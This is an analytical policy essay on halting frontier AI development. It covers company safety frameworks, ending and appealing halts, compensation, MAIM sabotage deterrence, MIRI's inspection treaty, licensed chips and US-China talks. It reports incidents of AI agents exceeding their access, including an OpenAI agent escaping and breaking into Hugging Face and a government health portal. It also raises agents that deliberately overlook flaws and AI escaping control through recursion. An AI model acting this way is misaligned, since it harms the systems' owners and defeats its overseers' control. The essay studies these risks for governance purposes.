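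Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

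That is a good argument against a long pause by one company. But if a company commits to halt only when it has a significant lead, the commitment may almost never apply. Amodei says that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If every company adopted the same condition, at most one at a time could be far enough ahead to stop, and in a close race none would be.

OpenAI's 2025 framework also said the company might relax its safeguard requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. Rodriguez describes this clause as permission to cut corners when someone else does. That is a little harsh, because OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective. But OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met these conditions, and it would have a strong commercial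 reason to decide that it had.

The companies still halted work later in 2026 despite these changes, so a company that weakens its written commitment may still stop, but outsiders have less basis for predicting when it will.

Small steps can weaken a rule without any change to its text. A rule might require a full safety assessment whenever a model is at least 25% more capable than its predecessor. A company could then release five models, each 20% more capable than the last, without triggering the rule, even though the fifth would be about 2.5 times as capable as the model the company started from. Comparing each model with the last one that had a full assessment would fix this, because the second release would be 44% more capable and trigger the rule. Risk can also build up across companies if each allows itself to add 20% to the risk that its rivals' models already pose.

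#### Grading the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues examined how much the companies had promised by scoring 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, with quotations and reasons for each score. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance.

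Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the gap with practices their peers already use.

| Group of criteria | Median score | Score with every peer's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
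| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

By the study's standard, a framework should commit the company to pausing development or deployment if it cannot achieve the required safeguards. Most companies instead use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like a pause, and it is unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. These findings suggest that companies' commitments to halt are usually too indefinite for an outsider to tell from the framework whether a company has broken them.

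Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores involve subjective judgement, measure whether a commitment exists rather than how good it is, and may not reflect what companies do in practice. One of them also helped devise the standard the study applies. They accept that some discretion may be practical, and companies can argue that their language is vague because they are writing rules for capabilities that do not exist yet. But a company could name the person who will decide today, even if it keeps discretion over how to respond.

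SB 53 may make companies' frameworks even vaguer, because if a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, its lawyers have a reason to remove every clear promise from it. A legislature can avoid this by specifying the minimum that a framework must promise, including the conditions for a halt.

### Deciding when work may resume

An order to halt development should state what evidence will end the halt, who will judge that evidence and by what date. If the halt ends whenever the developer or the regulator is "satisfied", nobody can tell whether it ended too early or has gone on too long. The evidence required depends on why the regulator ordered the halt.

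| Reason for the halt | What should end it |
|---|---|
| A suspected crossing, and inspectors find nothing | The inspectors' report, on the same day |
| Refusal of an inspection | A completed inspection, unless it finds a crossing |
| An escape or a security flaw | Repairs, followed by a clean test by people who did not make them |
| A model that has reached a forbidden capability | Safeguards that the rule specified in advance |
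| A deliberately hidden run | A full account of the work, and outside approval of each later run |

The fourth reason is the hardest to deal with, because there may be nobody who knows how to build the safeguards. In that case, the regulator should say that the halt has no expected end, so that a legislature can decide whether to continue it.

The threshold formula can help decide whether a repair is good enough. In an invented example, there is a 40% chance that a serious gap remains after the developer's repairs, and the developer's own testers would find such a gap 70% of the time. If they find nothing, the probability that a gap remains falls to 0.12/0.72, or about 17%. Two more weeks of halt would do 20 units of harm if the system is sound and bring a net benefit of 200 units if a gap remains, so the halt should continue as long as the probability is above 20/220, or about 9%. The developer's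 own clean test is therefore not enough. If an outside team with the same success rate also finds nothing, the probability falls to about 6% and work can resume.

The two tests must be independent, like the monitor's flag and the chip purchase, so the outside team must not tend to miss the same flaws as the developer. OpenAI's own agents are a poor substitute for an outside team, especially if they could deliberately overlook a flaw.

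Work should also resume in stages, with small runs before large ones. OpenAI did this in August, which let it check its safeguards before starting the largest run. But the September escape showed that new controls can pass those checks and still fail within weeks. An order could therefore require weekly inspections for the first two months after a restart, which would be much less disruptive than extending the halt.

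### Appeals

A developer needs a quick way to contest a halt, because a ruling in its favour a year later would be of little use. In the EU, a company can challenge a Commission decision before the General Court, but the decision stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. A case that takes years would outlast several generations of models.

A better model is the American law that gives owners of suspended food factories a hearing within two business days. A small panel with a judge and technical experts could examine the evidence behind the alarm and decide whether to lift, narrow or confirm the order. Narrowing it will often be best. For example, if the alarm came from one team's work, the panel could let the rest of the company resume its training runs.

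Secret evidence makes this harder, because the developer can't answer a charge it hasn't seen, but showing it an employee's complaint might expose the employee. British courts handle some national security cases with special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the secret material and argue for the excluded party without telling it what they have seen. The advocate can't ask the company whether an allegation has an innocent explanation, but this arrangement is still better than letting the regulator present its evidence unopposed.

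### Compensation after a false alarm

A developer that wins its appeal may still receive no money. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that bans on building around Lake Tahoe, totalling 32 months, did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. European courts are also strict about awarding damages. The European Commission unlawfully blocked a merger between the French electrical companies Schneider and Legrand in 2001, and a court annulled the decision the following year. Schneider claimed about €1.7 billion in damages and, after years of litigation, received €50,000.

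A law on AI halts would therefore have to create its own right to compensation. It could cover easily documented costs, such as idle chips, staff and unfulfilled contracts, but not expected profits. A developer whose missing logs helped cause the halt should receive less. Otherwise, a developer could keep poor records, trigger a halt and still be compensated in full.

If the money came out of the regulator's own budget, officials might hesitate to order a halt they thought necessary. A levy on frontier developers would avoid this. With 20 developers and one mistaken halt every two years at a cost of $200 million (again, invented figures), each would pay an average of $5 million a year. The levy could rise with the computing power a developer uses, so small companies would pay little.

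A mistaken 90-day halt could use up most of a developer's lead over competitors, and money cannot restore that lead. The developer might ask the regulator to make up for the lost time by shortening the next legally required waiting period for its models. The regulator should refuse, because people will need the full period to study the new model whether or not the earlier alarm was false.

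## Acting against a project in a rival state

A regulator's halt order has no force abroad, so a government that suspects a foreign project has to persuade the other government, put pressure on it or damage the project. Since 2025, much of the debate about damaging such projects has concerned Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither nuclear power dared to attack because the other could still have retaliated.

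### How MAIM is supposed to work

The proposal is aimed at bids for dominance, in which a state tries to get so far ahead in AI that no rival could resist it. It does not cover running a customer chatbot. The clearest case is what the paper calls an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI recursively improves itself. The paper's example is an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a human, copied 10,000 times. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year.

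Recursive self-improvement could turn a modest lead into an overwhelming one. If a state is six months ahead of its rival and capability doubles every four months (the numbers are invented), its models are about 2.8 times as capable as its rival's. If recursive self-improvement cuts the doubling time to one month, the same six-month lead makes them 64 times as capable. The state might then develop weapons its rival could not counter, such as a way to locate its nuclear submarines, and no longer have to fear nuclear retaliation.

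If the leading state keeps control of its AI, its rivals are at its mercy, and if it loses control, the AI threatens everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues think that letting AI develop better AI at full speed with today's safeguards would probably lead to loss of control. The rivals therefore have a strong reason to disable the project before it is finished, and they can do so because frontier AI depends on huge data centres that are hard to defend. A government that expects sabotage should decide against the project. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that the AI superpowers are already in this position, even though none has announced a policy of sabotage.

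The paper describes a series of increasingly harsh actions that states would take, starting with measures milder than missile strikes. The table lists these actions in general terms, and its last column is an interpretation.

| Step | What the state does | What the target can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Gathers information about the project | Little, since states spy on each other anyway |
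| Covert sabotage | Secretly slows or degrades the work | Perhaps nothing, if it blames an ordinary fault |
| Overt cyberattack | Openly disrupts a data centre or its power supply | Somebody wants the project stopped and doesn't mind being noticed |
| Physical attack | Damages a data centre or power plant | The attacker accepts a risk of war |
| Broader hostilities | Threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI | The conflict is no longer about one project |

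Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, and they propose several measures to keep states from attacking by mistake or escalating further than they intend. Governments would explain the escalation ladder to one another in advance, so nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They would improve their ability to disrupt projects electronically, to avoid using missiles. They would build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences in 1972. They would also keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, which threats may not deter.

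Inspection is the most useful of these measures for a government that is unsure what a rival is building. States would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would help them tell a dangerous project from a data centre that serves consumers. The paper suggests that AI systems might eventually carry out the inspections. They could examine the code on site and report only whether the project complies, so no foreign inspector would learn its secrets.

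The plan's ladder of responses warns a rival only if the rival notices each step and knows the reason for it, but covert sabotage works best when the rival blames a faulty machine. In their reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on identifying the attacker, because the risk of sabotage is a deterrent no matter who carries it out. They also say that a rival can learn from early attacks that it has crossed a line, but it could easily miss that message if all it sees is an unexplained malfunction.

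### The critics and the replies

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence and find most of the conditions for success missing or in doubt. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can usually tell who launched it, and enough of the victim's weapons will survive to retaliate. None of this is clearly true of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison is misleading because MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, not on retaliation. They liken it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. This answers the point about surviving a first strike, but a state would still have to recognise the project in time and be able to stop it.

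#### Lines that outsiders cannot see

MIRI regards the lack of clear, observable red lines as the main problem. Developers can't reliably predict a model's abilities, and engineers can add more after training. A model built to write ordinary software will also become better at AI research, so a developer can approach a red line without intending to. Because AI takes over research gradually, a rival can always advance by a step too small to justify an attack.

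Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they have named a line. They say a huge fleet of AIs designing its successors without human help would clearly justify disruption. They add that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a state that plans to act on what it sees needs good visibility more than one that doesn't. A foreign intelligence agency would usually see far less than METR, which spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic with the company's cooperation and still could not establish whether progress had more than doubled in speed.

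#### Too little warning

MIRI also objects that waiting until a state deploys automated researchers leaves almost no margin for error, since the process might be over before anyone could identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years.

Suppose a foreign agency needs two months to notice the change, one to confirm it and one to get a decision (these numbers are also invented). That leaves the agency eight months to act if the process takes a year, and no time if it takes four months. For the second case, Hendrycks and Khoja suggest a fallback in which inspections could support earlier red lines with wider safety margins. This brings them close to MIRI, which wants to move the lines back to the manufacture of advanced chips and their concentration in data centres. But the fallback is not available until the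 rival agrees to inspections.

#### Delay instead of denial

Sabotage may not stop a project. MIRI points out that developers watch training closely and can return to an earlier saved copy if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept advancing, though more slowly. MIRI acknowledges that these games are a limited sample.

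A simple calculation shows why delay may not deter anyone. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 units to a state and the project costs 10. If s is the probability that sabotage stops the project, then

expected value of racing = (1 − s) × 100 − 10

Racing is worthwhile unless sabotage works more than 90% of the time. If rivals also threatened a punishment worth 60 units, a 30% success rate would be enough to deter racing. A state that doubts its ability to stop a project is therefore tempted to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which MIRI considers much more dangerous. The calculation also assumes that rivals can still punish the winner, but they may be unable to if it achieves dominance.

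In the RAND paper *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argue that a state loses about as much by halting its own project as it would if a rival sabotaged it, so it may as well continue and hope that no rival does.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent a race. Threats tied to the riskiest methods might push a rival towards safer ones, and a rival that tried to protect its project would have less money for research. They add that if a rival fortified its data centres and rejected inspections despite repeated warnings, other states would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions.

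The last claim is too strong, because a state that has just suffered sabotage has an obvious defensive reason to fortify its data centres. Iraq's conduct before 2003 shows how easily observers misread a government that resists inspectors. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself recommends that developers protect their models against well-funded terrorists, though not against the most capable states. An outsider may struggle to tell these two levels of protection apart.

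#### Escalation

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a state would dare carry out the threat. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders could reasonably prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, especially if they weren't sure that superintelligence would be decisive or that their attack would work. Most governments also see training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these attitudes to change as security officials recognise the danger.

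Rehman and colleagues warn that a state with poor intelligence could attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja again blame this risk on the AI race, and argue that states would strike in a less orderly way without an agreed escalation ladder. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

The race supplies the motive for sabotage, but a doctrine of sabotage such as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) creates a new way to misread an accident. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that, in addition to the break-in at Hugging Face, Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If an escaped American agent got into a Chinese AI laboratory instead, Beijing might mistake the accident for a deliberate attack, because under MAIM both sides would have been preparing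 for one and deciding how to respond.

### A precise line or a vague one

A state that threatens force also has to decide how precisely it will define what it forbids. The political scientist Dan Altman, who has studied how governments get round each other's red lines, examines the Berlin blockade of 1948 and 1949 in *Advancing without Attacking* (2018). The Soviet Union closed the land routes to West Berlin without firing on anyone, so the Western allies could reopen them only by using force first. The allies flew supplies over the blockade instead, and the Soviets had to either let the aircraft through or be the first to use force by shooting them down.

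Altman's research identifies four weaknesses that invite such moves. The table applies them to AI, with invented examples.

| Weakness | A red line that has it | How a rival could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | No training run above 10^26 operations | Use 10% more and ask whether that is worth a war |
| Imprecise | No "substantial" automation of AI research | Insist that its AI systems only assist people |
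| Incomplete | No training of models above a certain capability | Improve an existing model after training |
| Unverifiable | No AI system may direct research on its successor | Do it on its own machines and deny it |

Making a line more precise fixes only one of these weaknesses, and it lets the rival know exactly how far it can go. Suppose a state would attack a rival whose AI systems did more than 80% of the work on their successors. If the state announces that figure, the rival can safely go up to 79%. If it says only that it won't tolerate "excessive" automation, a cautious rival might stop at 50%, but one that thinks nobody would fight over less than 90% might continue to 85% and provoke an attack it didn't expect.

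Hendrycks and Khoja defend some vagueness in red lines. American generals have said they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and no rival seems to want to test exactly where that line is. Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that laws often use words such as "reasonable" and still work. But those laws rely on courts to decide what "reasonable" means and on earlier judgments to guide people who want to obey, and two rival states have no such court. A national power cut is also much easier to recognise than a gradual change in who does the research.

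They accept that a line drawn at a term as vague as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) would not work, and want continuing talks to clarify ambiguous lines. A state could also specify its early steps while leaving the last one vague. For example, it might announce that it will demand an inspection if a rival builds a data centre above a stated size, without saying what it will do if the rival refuses. The rival could still stop just short of that size, but would gain less by doing so if the limit were set well below the level considered dangerous.

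#### Syria, 2012 to 2013

President Barack Obama drew a vague red line in August 2012 when he said his calculations about the Syrian civil war would change if the United States saw "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". He did not say how many weapons that meant or what he would do.

The first crossings of Obama's red line were small. In June 2013 the US government concluded with high confidence that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons several times over the previous year, killing an estimated 100 to 150 people. It responded by increasing its support for the opposition. On 21 August a much larger sarin attack struck Ghouta, outside Damascus. The US government put the death toll at 1,429, although other estimates were lower. Obama prepared air strikes but asked Congress to approve them first. Before Congress decided, the United States and Russia agreed that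 Syria would give up its chemical weapons under international inspection.

Critics say failing to carry out the threat damaged American credibility. Defenders point out that inspectors oversaw the removal or destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, which air strikes could not have achieved safely. Both views are partly right. The threat probably helped produce the agreement, but its vague wording and the months of argument over evidence had made small attacks seem tolerable. The disarmament was incomplete, and international investigators found that Syrian forces used sarin again in April 2017.

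A similar bargain over AI would be harder to verify. Inspectors could weigh Syria's declared chemicals, and removing most of them reduced the danger, but a government that hands over nine copies of a dangerous model and hides the tenth gives up almost nothing.

### What the attack on Osirak did to Iraq's programme

A successful attack can make the opponent more determined. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) uses new Iraqi sources to examine the aftermath.

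She found that before the attack Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build nuclear weapons but had no dedicated weapons programme. The attack led Saddam Hussein to start one in secret. Without the reactor, Iraq had to take a slower and technically harder route, but within a decade it was close to being able to make a weapon. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

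Supporters of the attack can argue that it gained Israel valuable time by leaving Iraq with a harder route to a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence suggests that it also increased the long-term danger. Nobody can know what Iraq would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone, and one case cannot show what preventive attacks usually achieve.

The worry carries over to AI because many frontier projects are commercial. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that a foreign government will turn a company's project into a bid for dominance. An attack raises this chance to 70%, but the damage lowers the chance that such a bid would succeed from 100% to 50%. The chance of a successful bid therefore rises from 20% to 35%. If the attack raised the chance of a bid only to 30%, the chance of a successful bid would fall to 15%. The result depends mostly on how the other government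 reacts, which the attacker can't measure beforehand.

An AI project might find it harder than Iraq did to rebuild in secret, because it needs large numbers of traceable chips. But the engineers would keep their knowledge, and a surviving copy of the model would let them resume where they stopped.

### A prohibition with inspections

MIRI has drafted an alternative, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI systems.

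Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. A hidden cluster just below that size would be little use for a large training run. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations. A cheat would have to connect many such clusters or find a much more efficient way to train.

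The draft calls for investigating suspicions first. States would share intelligence with a new international body, whistleblowers could report violations, and a state could request an inspection of a suspicious site. Given credible evidence of a dangerous violation, the draft allows responses ranging from sanctions to sabotage and military action against the hardware, including in countries that have not joined.

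MIRI's draft and MAIM can therefore both lead to the use of force. Under MAIM, a state first acts on its own judgement, based on what its spies have found, against a project that has broken no agreed rule. Under the draft, the red line comes earlier and is easier to measure, the suspected state has already promised to accept inspections, and refusing one is itself a breach. This is a large advantage for a government that is 27% sure of a violation, because it can ask for an inspection.

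A drawback of MIRI's draft agreement is that it would halt every frontier project, including the careful ones. Hendrycks and colleagues object to voluntary pauses without reliable verification because armed forces want the capabilities a pause would forbid, so each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own. MIRI's draft tries to supply both verification and enforcement, but MIRI concedes that the political will for the agreement does not exist and that better training methods could weaken its limits.

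#### A pause built into the chips

Governments could also build halting mechanisms into the hardware. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists "joint off-switches" among the measures that could make MAIM more stable, and suggests firmware that would let a chip check which country it is in and disable itself if it has been moved or tampered with. In one widely discussed design, a chip works only while it holds a valid digital licence.

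Suppose each licence lasts 30 days and both governments must sign it. If either government stops signing, the chips shut down over the next month, and they start again when it resumes signing. The halt requires no bombing, and a mistaken halt does no lasting damage to the equipment.

| | MAIM | MIRI's draft agreement | Licensed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A suspected bid for dominance | Evidence of banned training, research or hidden chips | One government withholds its signature |
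| First response to a weak suspicion | More spying, or covert sabotage | An inspection | Questions before the next renewal |
| Cost of a mistake | Damage and possible retaliation | Lost time, and perhaps leaked secrets | Lost time until the licences resume |
| Main weakness | The line is hard to see | It needs political agreement | It misses chips without the mechanism |

A shared switch would also let each government blackmail the other. If the licences covered chips in hospitals and banks, a trade dispute could become a national emergency, so an agreement would have to restrict licensing to large training clusters and limit the reasons for refusing to sign a licence. Hackers would have a strong incentive to attack the system, and engineers would have to update or replace millions of existing chips.

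Chinese chips are another obstacle. According to Reuters, Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy under licence, while China tries to build its own. He thinks China is many years behind. A switch that works only in American chips would affect Chinese projects less each year, so China would have to put the same mechanism in its own chips.

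### The US–China talks in December 2026

In September, the United States and China announced an AI dialogue and an incident channel, but neither includes limits on training, inspections or an understanding about sabotage. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported.

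VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the summit includes the understanding that humans must take part in major military decisions. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that President Xi called for AI always to remain under human control. His wording is broader than Bessent's, and neither specifies what a person would have to control. Udinmwen points out that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major.

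Bessent also called the American technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. China's leaders have no reason to find that reassuring, and a large enough lead would give them a motive for sabotage, according to the reasoning behind MAIM. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

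Some American politicians and researchers want to go further. Wang, one of the three people who proposed MAIM, wrote in a November essay that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people, and called on researchers to leave the "default path". VOA reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari shared the essay and called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. President Trump opposes global regulation of AI, so neither position is likely to become American policy soon.

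Trump has said that Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Tariffs seem likely to take up much of their meeting, but officials could make progress on the incident channel without a treaty by agreeing on when to use it, which the two sides have yet to do. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggested to VOA that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

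A hypothetical example shows how a reliable channel between governments could reduce uncertainty about intent. An American AI agent breaks into a Chinese laboratory, and Beijing thinks it 40% likely that Washington ordered the attack. Suppose that, within a day, Washington would report 90% of accidents but would falsely report only 30% of deliberate attacks as accidents. The probability that the attack was deliberate then falls to about 18% if Washington reports an accident within a day, and rises to about 82% if it doesn't.

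Silence from Washington would therefore be dangerous, and at present it might mean only that Washington did not know about the incident, just as OpenAI did not know about its own agents until a week after the Hugging Face attack. Triolo says both governments first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Until those exist, the two sides should wait several days before treating the lack of a call as evidence, and companies should have to report a possible escape before they finish investigating it.
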